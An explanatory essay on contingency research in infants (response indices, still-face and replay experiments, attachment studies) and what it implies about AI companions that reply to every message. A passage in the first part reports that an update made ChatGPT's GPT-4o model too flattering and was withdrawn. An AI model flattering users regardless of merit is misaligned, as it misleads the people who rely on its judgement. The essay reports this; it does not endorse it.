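# Always-responsive machines and their effects on human social expectations

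## What contingency means, and what makes a machine's replies nearly perfect

People learn what to expect of one another partly from how often, how fast and how reliably others respond to them. AI companions, chatbots built or used for an ongoing personal relationship, reply to every message at any hour, usually within seconds and mostly with approval. Does using them change what people expect of other people, and if so, what limits on the machines would that justify?

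Most of the relevant research concerns contingency, the degree to which one party's response depends on what the other has just done, as when a father coos back at his baby. Developmental psychologists have measured contingency in infants for decades, and researchers can use the same measures to compare a parent with a machine. The measures also help to separate three properties of AI companions that people often discuss as one: prompt replies, constant availability and constant approval. Some of these can be present without the others. An emergency line operator answers at once, day and night, without flattering callers, while a grandmother who takes calls only on Sundays may approve of everything she hears.

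### Two probabilities

How could an infant tell that an event depends on what she did? The developmental psychologist John S. Watson (1997), in *Contingency and its two indices within conditional probability analysis*, compared four possible grounds for the judgement: contiguity (the event came close to the act in time), correlation, conditional probability and logical implication. He judged conditional probability the most powerful statistically, in part because it yields two numbers. One runs forward in time and the other backward:

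- **Sufficiency index:** the probability that a response follows an act within a set time.
- **Necessity index:** the probability that a response was preceded by an act within a set time.

Suppose an infant babbles 20 times. Her caregiver answers 8 of the babbles within two seconds and makes 4 more such responses with no babble before them, for 12 in all. The sufficiency index is 8/20 = 0.40 and the necessity index is 8/12 = 0.67. If a chatbot user sends 20 messages and gets a reply to each, both indices are 20/20 = 1. Every act gets a response and no response comes without an act, which is the definition of perfect contingency. If the app also sends 5 unprompted notifications, the sufficiency index stays at 1 and the necessity index falls to 20/25 = 0.80.

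Neither index can replace the other. A caregiver who talks almost without pause will "answer" nearly every babble by accident, so the sufficiency index will be high and the necessity index low. A caregiver who speaks only when the baby does, and then only one time in ten, will have a low sufficiency index and a high necessity index. *Responsiveness and Dependency Are Different Aspects of Social Contingencies* (1994) made a similar point with data on the smiles of mothers and infants, showing that the single statistical association researchers had widely relied on combined two independent aspects of contingency.

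Watson also hypothesized that children learn to use the forward probability before the backward one, and he cited evidence that adults do not find the two equally salient. If the forward probability stays easier to notice, a few unprompted notifications may change a user's impression of a chatbot less than the drop from 1 to 0.80 suggests, though this is a guess based on his hypothesis.

Both indices need a time limit, and the result can depend on which limit is chosen. A friend who answers every text after three hours scores 0 if the limit is one hour and 1 if it is a day. So latency, the time between an act and the response to it, needs to be measured separately.

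Availability is the share of a person's attempts to reach a partner that succeed. The indices leave it out because they count acts only once an exchange is under way. In another invented example, a friend picks up the phone 3 times in 10 and, once on the line, responds to 90% of what her caller says. The chance that she responds to something the caller wants to say is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. For a chatbot that is reachable 99% of the time and answers everything, the figure is 0.99. Nearly all of the gap comes from availability, since the friend is almost as responsive as the machine while she is on the phone.

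### What else is perfectly contingent

In ordinary life, the things that respond to us perfectly are mostly parts of ourselves. In *The Role of Second-Person Information in the Development of Social Understanding*, Moore and Barresi (2017) distinguish between a person's own movements, which have perfectly contingent effects on what she sees and feels, and other people, who respond only some of the time even when they are attentive.

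Infants can detect perfect contingency by five months. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, sat 20 five-month-olds in front of two screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of the previous infant's legs. The recording served as a yoked control, a comparison that provides the same kind of stimulation but does not time it to the infant's own behaviour. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, and 16 of the 20 favoured them. Another 20 infants did the same when a tray and a large bib hid their real legs (66%, and 17 of 20), so they must have been comparing the picture with the feel of their own kicking. Three-month-olds showed no reliable preference as a group, though individual infants divided their looking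 more unevenly between the screens. Bahrick and Watson suggested that infants may use perfect contingency to identify themselves and imperfect contingency to identify everything else.

By these indices, a chatbot that scores 1 and 1 is closer to the infant's own legs than to any human being, but the comparison holds only for timing. The live picture matched each kick in every detail and without a noticeable wait, while a chatbot replies after a pause and adds things the user did not supply and often could not have predicted. The comparison therefore does not imply that adults take chatbots for extensions of themselves. People normally leave some bids for attention unanswered, so a partner who never does is statistically unlike a person.

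### Whether the response fits, and whether it approves

Moore and Barresi observe that if someone points out a colourful bird, a companion is likely to look at it or remark on it, not to scratch an armpit. A prompt scratch would be just as contingent, but it would lack what they call relevance. This is why researchers on parenting distinguish contingency from sensitivity. A caregiver is sensitive when they notice a child's signals, read them correctly and answer them promptly and fittingly.

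More contingent mothers are not always judged more sensitive. Bornstein and Manian (2013), in *Maternal responsiveness and sensitivity reconsidered*, filmed 335 European American mothers at home with their five-month-olds, timed their responses to each other, and separately rated each mother's sensitivity. Sensitivity ratings rose with contingency only up to the point where a mother's responses became statistically distinguishable from chance. Mothers who were more contingent than that were rated less sensitive.

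How someone responds can matter more than whether they respond. Murray, De Pascalis and colleagues (2016), in *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication*, filmed mothers and infants face to face from the first week to the ninth. From the fifth week on, infants repeated a smile, a coo or a speech-like mouth movement after 6.9 seconds on average if the mother had responded to the last one, and after 8.8 seconds if she had ignored it. But once the analysis accounted for responses that came with a smile, contingency alone had no detectable effect. The overall share of behaviours a mother answered also did not predict how sociable her infant became over the following weeks, while her mirroring of the infant's expressions and her smiling responses did. The study was observational, and mothers who smile and mirror a lot may differ in other ways too, but the findings count against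 treating the reply rate as the cause of these effects.

A smile in answer to a baby's coo is already close to approval. Approval is easier to separate from responsiveness in adult conversation, where a partner can reply promptly and relevantly but still disagree. Affirmation means agreeing with a user's views and validating them, and it is usually called sycophancy when it is given whether or not it is warranted. OpenAI unintentionally demonstrated the difference between responsiveness and affirmation in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. Users got a reply to every message before and after the withdrawal, and only the degree of affirmation changed.

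Adults also draw on all of these qualities to form an overall impression of how much a partner understands, values and cares for them. Psychologists call this perceived partner responsiveness. Because it is a perception, the partner's reply rate isn't enough to determine it.

### Attachment and the Strange Situation

Many studies of infants test whether responsive care leads to secure attachment. Attachment, as the psychiatrist John Bowlby used the word, is the bond that makes an infant seek out a particular caregiver when frightened, tired or hurt, and use that caregiver as a base for exploring the rest of the time. In Bowlby's account, the infant learns from experience what to expect, including whether the caregiver will come when needed. Attachment research is therefore relevant to social expectations in general, though it began with a much narrower concern about early separation.

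The psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised the standard test of attachment, the Strange Situation, for infants of about 12 to 18 months. It takes about twenty minutes in an unfamiliar playroom. A stranger joins the caregiver and infant. The caregiver leaves the infant with the stranger, comes back, and later leaves the infant alone. The stranger returns first, then the caregiver. Observers mainly score what the infant does at the two reunions with the caregiver. A secure infant greets the caregiver or goes to her for comfort, calms down and returns to play. An avoidant infant ignores her or turns away. A resistant infant wants contact but also fights it, and doesn't calm down. Later researchers added a disorganized category for infants who freeze or behave in contradictory ways. Avoidant, resistant and disorganized infants are all classed as insecure.

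Many secure infants cry when the caregiver leaves, so crying alone does not indicate insecurity. The classification describes a relationship rather than a child, since the same infant may be secure with one parent and insecure with the other. In most samples, roughly half to two thirds of infants are classified as secure. The midrange hypothesis claims that moderate contingency predicts this security better than very low or very high contingency.

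### How often parents respond

Parents leave many of their infants' signals unanswered. By Hsu's figures, drawn from two earlier studies, mothers respond to roughly 50 to 65% of non-distress sounds and 85% of cries. Murray and colleagues found much lower rates in the first nine weeks, even though they had asked the mothers to engage with their babies. Mothers responded to 28% of all the infant behaviours coded. They responded to 37% of social expressions and 38% of signs of distress, but only 8% of mouth movements with no social character.

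Much of the disagreement is about what to count. To avoid the artificiality of short filmed sessions, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Event‐Based Analyses to Assess Maternal Contingent Responses*, had 56 infants wear a recorder in a shirt pocket at home for at least eight hours on each of two or three days. A speech-recognition model labelled the sounds, and any maternal vocalization that began within a set time after the infant's sound ended counted as a response. Mothers responded within two seconds to 30% of babbling and similar sounds and 30% of distress sounds. Those rates are probably too high, because in 12 families where people also labelled the sounds, the software overestimated the two-second rates by 9 percentage points for non-distress sounds and 13 points for distress. The true figures may be nearer 20%.

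Hu and colleagues also show how much a raw rate depends on how much the mother talks. They computed Yule's Q, which compares the odds that a mother starts to speak just after an infant sound with the odds that she does so at any other time. The formula is Q = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1), where OR is the ratio of those odds. A value of 0 means the infant's sound makes no difference, and +1 is the maximum. The values below are for non-distress sounds, in all the usable recordings and in the 20 five-minute stretches per family with the most vocalizing.

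| Time limit | Rate, all recordings | Yule's Q | Rate, most vocal stretches | Yule's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 2 seconds | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 3 seconds | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 4 seconds | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 5 seconds | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Extending the time limit for a response from one second to five raises the response rate by half but barely changes Q. In the most vocal stretches, the response rate is higher but Q is lower, because mothers were talking more and a larger share of their apparent responses was coincidental. The highest Q in the table, 0.16, means that the odds of a mother speaking were only about 1.4 times as high after an infant's sound as at other times.

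Caregivers also respond without speaking. *A Contextual Approach to Characterizing Caregiver Responsiveness* reports an average response rate of 62% among 50 mothers in a rural area of The Gambia, but a rate of only 22% for verbal responses. Touch, looks, smiles and non-speech sounds made up much of the rest, so an audio recording would have missed most of the responses. Overall response rates varied widely, with a quarter of the mothers at or below 36% and a quarter at or above 89%. *Maternal Responsiveness to Infant Distress* found that mothers in Uganda were more likely than those in the United Kingdom to make no active response to distress, and that mothers in both places were more likely to make none when their infants were six months old than at three months. There is therefore no single human rate to compare a machine with, although no average in any of these studies comes close to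 100%.

When mothers answer their infants aloud, they often answer quickly. *Temporal Coordination in Mother–Infant Vocal Interaction* found that 42% of American mothers' vocal responses and 45% of Lebanese mothers' came within half a second of the end of the infant's utterance.

Murray and colleagues also found that only 9 to 15% of the mothers' behaviour was a response to anything, which is close to a necessity index of 0.1. This figure is rarely quoted, but it is the one that differs most from a chatbot's. The mothers mostly talked, smiled and made faces on their own initiative. A chatbot responds to perhaps three times as large a share of its partner's behaviour as these mothers did, but responses make up seven to eleven times as large a share of its own output.

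### AI companions on the same measures

A companion's score is nearly perfect because of how the software runs. The language model does nothing between messages. When a message arrives, the program passes it to the model with some stored text, and the model generates a reply. Each message triggers one reply, which gives a sufficiency index of 1, and nothing else triggers a reply, which gives a necessity index of 1. Most software that answers requests works this way, and nobody had to choose this behavior specifically for companions.

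How quickly a machine replies depends on the medium. Written replies typically begin to appear within a few seconds, or later if the model first works through a problem. Spoken replies used to be slow because one program transcribed the user's words, a second composed an answer and a third read it aloud. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said its older voice system took an average of 2.8 or 5.4 seconds to reply, depending on the model, while the new one, which handled sound directly, averaged 0.32 seconds. Fewer than half of the mothers' vocal responses came within half a second, so the new system's average reply was faster than most of theirs. Network delays can lengthen the wait, and so can the time the software takes to judge whether the speaker has finished.

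Memory affects how well a reply fits more than whether the machine replies. A model by itself retains nothing between exchanges, so the program resupplies the earlier conversation each time, up to a maximum length. For anything older, the program relies on saved notes or a search of past chats. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved facts to the user's whole chat history. A companion can therefore bring up a remark from months ago if the search finds it.

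Developers add unprompted messages deliberately, and these lower the necessity index below 1. Companion apps such as Replika send notifications that invite the user back. Meta confirmed in July 2025 that it was testing follow-up messages from chatbots made with its AI Studio tool. A chatbot could send one only within 14 days of a conversation and only to a user who had written at least five messages, and it was to stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. If a user writes five messages, gets five replies and ignores the follow-up, the necessity index is 5/6, or 0.83. A companion app would have to send nine unprompted messages for every reply to lower its index to that of the mothers whom Murray and colleagues filmed.

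Companions fall short of perfect in several ways, but most of these failures weaken their counterpart of sensitivity without changing the sufficiency index. If the model misunderstands a message, the user still gets an immediate reply, but it answers something she didn't mean. If the companion's notes have lost her sister's name, the reply is just as fast but less fitting. A safety filter may replace the model's answer with a fixed text, which arrives just as quickly but is contingent on her message only in that the message triggered it.

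Outages and usage caps reduce availability. On 10 June 2025, many users could not rely on ChatGPT for about ten hours. That is about 0.1% of a year, but it is a long time for someone in distress.

A model update changes none of these measures. Replies still come at the same speed and the same hours, but their tone and patterns may differ from the day before. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

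## Experiments with infants: interrupted, delayed and altered responses

An infant cannot say what she expects of her mother, so researchers change how the mother responds and watch what the infant does.

### When the mother stops responding

Most of these experiments use the still-face procedure, which the psychologist Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978. A mother plays with her infant face to face for a few minutes. Then she keeps looking towards the infant but goes silent and expressionless, and does not respond to anything the infant does. After a minute or more she starts playing again. During the still face, infants typically look at her less, smile less and fuss more, and some stay upset after she resumes. *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009) reviewed more than 80 studies that used the procedure. According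 to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, the reaction appears reliably from two months of age and shows that infants expect a response, because otherwise they would have no reason to react when none came.

The still-face effect is poor evidence that infants are sensitive to contingency. The still face removes contingency, but it also removes the mother's smile, her voice and nearly all her movement, and a blank face may be unpleasant to look at. Researchers who varied these elements separately within the still-face procedure found that infants of three to six months reacted when the face stopped moving but not when only the voice, the touch or the contingency changed. Other methods do show that infants of this age are sensitive to contingency.

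If the reaction to a still face is present at birth, infants can hardly have learned it from their caregivers. In *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017) had an experimenter go still for three minutes in front of each of 84 newborns, the youngest two hours old. The newborns looked at her 6.7 times a minute beforehand and 5.4 times a minute during the still face. Bouts of crying became more than four times as frequent, though they remained rare. In an earlier experiment by Nagy, newborns whose partner never went still showed no such changes. When the team repeated the procedure, usually a day or more later, the newborns reacted again, but this time they went back to looking at the experimenter as often as before once she resumed interacting. They may have done so because they had learned something from the first interruption or just because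 they were older.

Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that two other teams found no still-face effect in newborns. One of those teams followed 28 infants whose mothers gave them extra skin-to-skin contact and 52 control infants. The effect appeared at one month in the skin-to-skin group but only at three months in the control group. It may have appeared earlier because extra holding gives infants more practice at being responded to, although holding could also speed up development in other ways.

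Comparisons between cultures test the role of experience more directly, since infants in some places get far more face-to-face play than infants in others. Wefers, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022) compared infants in the German city of Münster, where parents often play face to face with them, and Kichwa infants in rural Ecuador, who spend more time in body contact, in *Universality without uniformity*. They predicted that infants would react most when an adult interrupted the kind of interaction they knew best. A female stranger ran the usual still-face procedure and a version based on touch. In the touch version, she kept a neutral face while she handled the infant's feet, arms and upper body and picked the infant up. She then put the infant back in the seat and stopped responding. Between 44 and 47 infants completed each test. The table shows the share of time they spent looking at her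 face before and during the interruption.

| Test and age | Münster, before | Münster, during | Kichwa, before | Kichwa, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still face, 3 months | 56% | 38% | 69% | 24% |
| Still face, 4.5 months | 45% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Touch, 3 months | 34% | 35% | 59% | 29% |
| Touch, 4.5 months | 32% | 36% | 53% | 30% |

Half of the prediction came true. When the touching stopped, Kichwa infants looked away and smiled less, while the Münster infants did neither. But the Münster infants did not react more strongly to the still face. At three months, looking fell by 45 percentage points among the Kichwa infants and by 18 among the Münster infants. Fussing and crying rose about equally in the two groups, whichever kind of interaction the stranger broke off. The Kichwa infants also looked at her more to begin with, especially while she was touching them, so their looking could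 drop by more.

Vreden, Ndyareeba and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants*, ran the still-face procedure with 138 ten-month-olds. Positive emotion fell at all three sites. Distress rose in a British city and in urban Uganda, but not reliably in rural Uganda, where mothers and older children carry infants on their backs for much of the day. Vreden and colleagues suggest that these infants expect less face-to-face play and so mind less when it stops. They also note that the infants may have been just as upset but shown it less, and that the sites differed in income, schooling and household size as well as in care. The findings are compatible with learned expectations but do not rule out these other explanations.

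### When the mother's image is a replay

A better test of contingency keeps the mother's smiles and voice and removes only their connection to what the infant does. In the double-video method, mother and infant sit in separate places and see and hear each other live over closed-circuit television. The researcher records the mother during a good stretch of play and later shows the infant the recording. The replay is a yoked control, in which the mother is as lively as before but no longer responds to the infant.

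Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen reported in 1985 that infants of 6 to 12 weeks became upset during the replay. The sample was tiny, and because the replay came after the live play, the infants may just have been getting fussier, as young infants tend to after several minutes in front of a screen. A later team put the replay between two live periods and switched between them without a visible break. Their two-month-olds still reacted to the replay, and the reaction eased when the live mother returned, which fussiness that builds up over time cannot easily explain. However, Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian, in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?* (1998), found no reliable difference in how infants of the same age responded to live and replayed mothers.

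The mixed results are less surprising given how few of their infants' behaviours mothers normally answer. In the first nine weeks, the mothers whom Murray and De Pascalis filmed answered only 28%. If an infant does ten things during a minute of replay, she misses only about three responses, and the recorded mother will seem to supply some of those by chance. A two-month-old therefore has very little evidence that anything has changed, and her failure to react may mean that she expects nothing, or only that a minute was too short for her to notice.

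### When the response comes late

The same equipment can delay the mother's responses instead of replaying them. Tricia Striano, Anne Henning and colleagues used it to test lags of one to three seconds with infants of three and six months, changing only the timing. Even a one-second lag reduced how long three-month-olds looked at their mothers.

A one-second video lag can disrupt turn-taking as well as make an infant wait. In live play the infant coos, the mother answers, and the infant takes another turn. With a lag, the mother's answer may arrive after the infant has moved on, so it overlaps the next coo and appears to answer the wrong one. The mother also sees the infant's reactions late, which makes the infant seem slow to respond. Infants may be detecting the disordered turn-taking as much as the delay.

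Older studies of learning avoid this problem to some extent, since the reward does not depend on a mother's ability to keep up. In *Delayed Reinforcement and Vocalization Rates of Infants* (1971), Craig Ramey and Linda Ourth rewarded infants of three, six and nine months for vocalizing. The infants vocalized more when the reward came at once, but not when it came three or six seconds later. In 1967, Watson had also put the limit for this kind of learning at about three seconds. Infants don't seem to connect what they did with an event that comes later than that, even if the event depends entirely on their action.

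Caregivers mostly respond quickly enough for infants to learn from the response. *Human turn-taking development* describes two observational analyses of mothers. In the first, mothers' responses to three-month-olds were most likely to be contingent within one second. The later analysis extended this period to three seconds for four-month-olds.

Infants can also anticipate an event over a longer period if it is part of a routine. In *Not Just Being Lifted*, Fantasia, Markova and colleagues (2016) filmed 23 mothers picking up their three-month-olds. In a normal pick-up, the infants tensed their bodies as the mother approached and tensed further when she took hold of them. The mothers then repeated the action but paused for six seconds with their hands on the infant's waist. Fantasia and colleagues concluded that the infants were sensitive to the pause. Because the mother started the sequence,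 the infants were expecting the next step of a familiar action, not a response to something they had done.

The three-second figure describes how infants discover a contingency, not how long people will tolerate waiting once they understand one. These experiments set no limit for adults, who can wait a day for a reply and still know which letter it answers.

### Where the infant's standard comes from

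Experiments with replayed and delayed responses suggest that infants can notice when a partner's responses no longer fit what the infants do, but they do not show how infants come to treat one level of contingency as normal. Infants might be born preferring as much contingency as they can get, or a moderate amount. Or they might learn a standard from their caregivers, in which case a different kind of partner could in principle teach them a different one.

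The developmental psychologist Ann Bigelow found a way to separate these possibilities in *Infants' Sensitivity to Familiar Imperfect Contingencies in Social Interaction* (1998). Mothers vary widely in how contingent they are, so the same stranger will be more contingent than some infants' mothers and less than others'. Bigelow compared how four- and five-month-old infants responded to their mothers and to strangers, and related the infants' responses to how contingent each adult was.

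Bigelow found that infants responded most to strangers whose contingency, or rate of response to the infant, resembled their mother's. This fits the idea that infants learn at home how much contingency to expect. Suppose Ana's mother answers 30% of her smiles and Ben's mother answers 70% of his. If infants learn the standard at home, Ana should respond best to a stranger who answers 30% and Ben to one who answers 70%. If infants simply preferred more contingency, both should respond better to the 70% stranger. If all infants preferred a moderate amount, both should respond best to a stranger somewhere in the middle.

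Bigelow and Rochat found the same thing in younger infants in *Two-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Social Contingency* (2006). They filmed 29 infants with their mothers and with strangers and measured how contingently each partner responded to the other's smiles and vocalizations. The infants responded less to a stranger who was either less or more contingent than their mother.

Bigelow's studies are the closest that infant research comes to showing a learned social expectation. The still-face procedure shows at most that infants expect some response from a partner. Bigelow's studies suggest that infants expect a particular amount of responsiveness, that this amount differs between infants, and that they carry the expectation over from their mother to strangers. If adults carried over expectations in the same way after long use of a chatbot, someone used to a reply to every message would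 respond less warmly to a friend who answers half of them. But Bigelow's infants had spent their whole lives with the mother who set the standard, whereas an adult who starts using a chatbot already has decades of experience with people. Neither study tested whether a second partner can change the standard set by the first, or whether an infant can hold different standards for different partners.

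There is also a serious problem with reading the results causally, because nobody assigned infants at random to mothers of different contingency. The strangers' contingency arose naturally in play, so it depended partly on the infants. An infant with a long, obvious smile is easy to answer, and both her mother and a stranger will tend to score high with her. If she is tired when she meets the stranger, she smiles less and responds less, and the stranger either misses the faint signals or works hard to catch every one. Either way, the stranger's score moves away from the mother's when the infant is unresponsive. This could produce the same result as Bigelow's even if the infant had not learned any standard.

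A stranger who matches the mother's rate may also match her in other ways. Sauciuc, Zlakowska and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants*, describe earlier work as showing that infants respond more to strangers whose responses resemble familiar ones in level and content. An infant may be recognizing a familiar style of play rather than the contingency rate itself.

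Researchers could settle much of this by training the adults. They would randomly assign infants to several weeks of regular play with someone who answers, say, 30% or 80% of their smiles, and then introduce each infant to new partners at both levels. If the standard is learned and can still change, infants should come to favour the level they were assigned. *Early developmental changes in the timing of turn-taking* cites several experiments that made a simpler comparison, randomly assigning infants to receive either contingent or yoked responses. Contingent responses improved the quality of the infants' vocalizations and their turn-taking, but the experiments measured only short-term effects and did not test what the infants then expected of other people.

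### Do infants turn away from perfect contingency?

If infants learn their standard from caregivers, they could in principle learn to expect a perfect one, but a well-known theory implies that their development works against this. Gergely and Watson (1999), in *Early social-emotional development*, proposed that infants first seek perfect contingency, which teaches them about their own bodies, and at about three months switch to preferring high but imperfect contingency, which directs them towards other people. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, say that in Watson's account the preference begins at four months, and add that Csibra and Gergely later linked it to turn-taking in conversation. On this theory, a six-month-old would find a partner who answered everything perfectly less attractive than an ordinary, fallible parent.

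The main evidence is the experiment in which five-month-olds preferred a recording of another baby's legs to a live picture of their own. Bahrick and Watson also checked whether the infants were simply more interested in somebody else's legs. They recorded 20 more five-month-olds and, a few minutes later, showed each infant its own recording next to the live picture, with a bib hiding the real legs. Both screens showed the same legs in the same clothes. The infants spent 69% of their looking time on the recording, and 18 of the 20 favoured it.

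The evidence for a switch at three months is much weaker. Of the 29 three-month-olds, 14 spent less than 40% of their looking time on the other baby, 12 spent more than 60%, and only 3 fell in between. Bahrick and Watson thought that some of these infants might already have switched while others had not, but they conceded that the split could instead come from infants favouring the left or the right screen. They did not follow the same infants over time, so they did not observe the switch directly.

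A bigger difficulty is that one screen was perfectly contingent and the other was not contingent at all, so the experiment never offered imperfect contingency. The five-month-olds' choice shows that they had lost interest in perfect contingency, at least in a picture of their own legs, which gave them no information beyond what they could already feel. To show that they preferred high but imperfect contingency, a researcher would have to offer it alongside the other two.

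Imitating an infant comes close to such a test, because the infant controls both when the adult acts and what the adult does. Sauciuc and colleagues had an experimenter visit 16 infants of six and a half months at home and respond to them in four ways, for two minutes each. In one condition she copied everything the infant did, as a mirror would. In another she responded whenever the infant acted, but with something unrelated, such as waving and saying hello, or tapping her face and saying a nonsense word. The infants watched her more, smiled more and approached her more when she copied them. They also tested her more often, for example by repeating an action or speeding it up.

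So six-month-olds preferred the more contingent of two highly contingent partners. This counts against the simple idea that infants of this age prefer moderately responsive partners. It is weaker evidence against Gergely and Watson's account, because a person who copies a baby is always slightly late and never exact, so her contingency is high but imperfect. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the other condition, in which the experimenter cycled through three set actions that would have been odd replies to almost anything. Contingency was not the only factor that mattered, since the infants' attention, smiling and approach all fell when the experimenter copied their body movements but kept her face still and stayed silent.

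Experiments with touch are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Self or (M)other?*, Maister, Hodossy and colleagues (2020) showed 21 infants aged six to eight months two copies of a video side by side, one running three seconds behind the other. In the video, a brush stroked a woman's cheek every six seconds, and an experimenter stroked the infant's cheek in time with one of the copies. The infants looked longer at the copy that matched what they felt when the woman was their mother, but showed no preference when she was a stranger. Maister and colleagues also cite a study in which infants aged seven and ten months preferred to watch a doll's legs being stroked in time with their own. According to the theory, all these infants should have stopped preferring perfect matches months earlier.

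A defender of the theory could answer that nobody was responding to the infants in these experiments. The infants sat still, and the match was between a touch they felt and a touch they saw, so nothing they did produced it. Infants could lose interest in partners who respond perfectly and still be interested in sights that match a touch. But by the same reasoning, the original leg experiments are not enough to support the theory's claims about social preference, since infants watching their own legs on a screen were not interacting with a partner either.

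The touch experiment also suggests that the preference varies with experience. Maister and colleagues had filmed the infants playing with their mothers, and those who most strongly preferred the matching video of their mother had less coordinated play with her. Maister and colleagues cite a similar finding from Markova and Legerstee, in which three-month-olds with less attuned mothers looked more when their mothers imitated them than during natural play, and infants with highly attuned mothers did the reverse. Both results are correlations, and 21 infants is a small sample for a correlation.

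These findings may differ from Bigelow's because the studies measured different things. Bigelow counted smiles and vocalizations directed at a partner, and found that infants responded best to the level of contingency they were used to. The other two studies measured looking, and found that the infants with the least coordinated mothers were the most drawn to perfect matches and imitation. But infants look for a long time at things that are new or puzzling as well as at things they like. An infant whose mother rarely follows her lead might stare at a partner who copies her every move and still smile more at one who behaves like her mother.

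## Observations of caregivers and infants: responsiveness and later attachment

Bigelow's studies suggest that infants get used to the amount of response they receive at home, but the studies don't show whether some amounts are better for infants than others. To find out, researchers film mothers and infants at play in the first months of life and measure how closely each one's behavior follows the other's. They then put the same infants through the Strange Situation at about a year old.

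### From film to a measure of contingency

Coders score the mother and the infant separately for each second of film. They score each behaviour on a scale, which for the mother's face might run from a frown through a neutral expression to a broad smile. Two and a half minutes of play yield 150 scores per person for each behaviour.

Researchers then fit a time-series model, which predicts a person's score in one second from both people's scores in the seconds just before. For the infant, the core of the model is:

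infant now = a + b₁ × (infant over the last 3 seconds) + b₂ × (mother over the last 3 seconds)

The first coefficient, b₁, measures self-contingency, or how well the infant's own recent behaviour predicts their next behaviour. The second, b₂, measures how closely the infant tracks the mother. The model needs b₁ as well as b₂ because a smiling infant will probably still be smiling a second later whatever the mother does. Without b₁, two people who happened to smile for the same ten seconds would seem to be responding to each other. A second equation with the roles reversed measures how closely the mother tracks the infant.

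The tracking coefficient differs from the sufficiency index. A mother who met every coo and cry with the same broad smile would have a sufficiency index of 1 but a tracking coefficient near 0, because her expression would not change with the infant's.

### Eighty-four pairs, filmed at 4 months and tested at 12

Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues (2010), in *The origins of 12-month attachment*, filmed 132 mothers with their first-born four-month-olds in a New York laboratory. Eighty-four pairs returned for the Strange Situation at 12 months. Mothers who did not return most often said they had gone back to work. Of the 84 infants, 47 were secure, 17 disorganized, 16 (19%) resistant and 4 (5%) avoidant. This mix is unusual, since in other samples about 9% of infants are resistant and 15% avoidant. The study provides almost no evidence about avoidance because four infants were too few to analyse as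 a group.

The coders scored gaze, facial expression, touch and position for both partners, and voice for the infant. They also combined gaze and expression into an overall engagement score, which for the infant included voice and head position. Beebe and colleagues then ran the model on eight pairings of a mother's behaviour with an infant's, and on one pairing of two of the infant's own behaviours. The table shows where the insecure groups differed from the secure one.

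| Group | Higher than in secure pairs | Lower than in secure pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All insecure infants (37) | Tracking of mother's engagement; self-contingency of touch | Tracking of mother's touch; self-contingency of engagement |
| Their mothers | None | Self-contingency of gaze and position |
| Resistant infants (16) | Tracking of mother's engagement | Tracking of mother's touch; self-contingency of engagement |
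| Their mothers | None | Self-contingency of position |
| Disorganized infants (17) | Self-contingency of touch | Self-contingency of engagement |
| Their mothers | Self-contingency of facial expression | Tracking of infant's engagement and touch; self-contingency of gaze and position |

The resistant infants tracked their mothers' engagement more closely than secure infants did. The coefficient was 0.21 for resistant infants and 0.04 for secure infants, and the latter was too small to distinguish from zero. But the resistant infants' engagement followed their mothers' touch less than secure infants' did. Beebe and colleagues read this as a way of coping with touch that the infants disliked and could not escape, by tuning out the mother's hands while monitoring her face.

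The disorganized group differed in how mothers tracked their infants' touch. Mothers of secure infants touched more affectionately when their infants touched more, with a coefficient of 0.20. Among mothers of disorganized infants, this link was absent or even slightly reversed, at −0.10.

As Beebe and colleagues had predicted, tracking in insecure pairs was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than in secure pairs, but only infants showed the higher tracking. Depending on the group, mothers of insecure infants tracked their infants either as closely as mothers of secure infants did or less closely. A machine that responds to a person is in the mother's position, where the study links insecurity only to too little tracking.

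The mothers' behaviour was also associated with later attachment. Among mothers of insecure infants, 42% spent at least 30 of the 150 seconds with their faces pushed close to the infant's, compared with 12% of mothers of secure infants. In 52% of insecure pairs and 21% of secure pairs, the mother moved in at least once as the infant turned away, a pattern the researchers call "chase and dodge". Mothers who smiled or looked playfully surprised while their infants were distressed tended to have infants who behaved in a more disorganized way at 12 months (r = 0.27). Beebe and colleagues say these analyses are exploratory and need replication, because they often measured the same behaviour in several ways and the result depended on the measure.

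The contingency results need similar caution. Each of the three comparisons involved 36 tests, and 20 of the 108 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about five, so the overall pattern is probably not luck. However, the comparisons overlap because they all use the same 47 secure infants, and this study can't show which of the 20 results would replicate. Coders also agreed only moderately on the attachment categories (a kappa of 0.55 for secure, avoidant and resistant, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

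### The midrange hypothesis

The best direct evidence that moderate contingency goes with secure attachment comes from *Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy* (2001), an earlier study by much of the same team, led by Joseph Jaffe. The team studied only vocal timing. They divided recordings of four-month-olds and their partners into quarter-second intervals and measured how closely one voice's rhythm of sound and silence followed the other's. According to Beebe and colleagues, moderate coordination predicted secure attachment at 12 months, high coordination predicted resistant or disorganized attachment, and low coordination predicted avoidant attachment.

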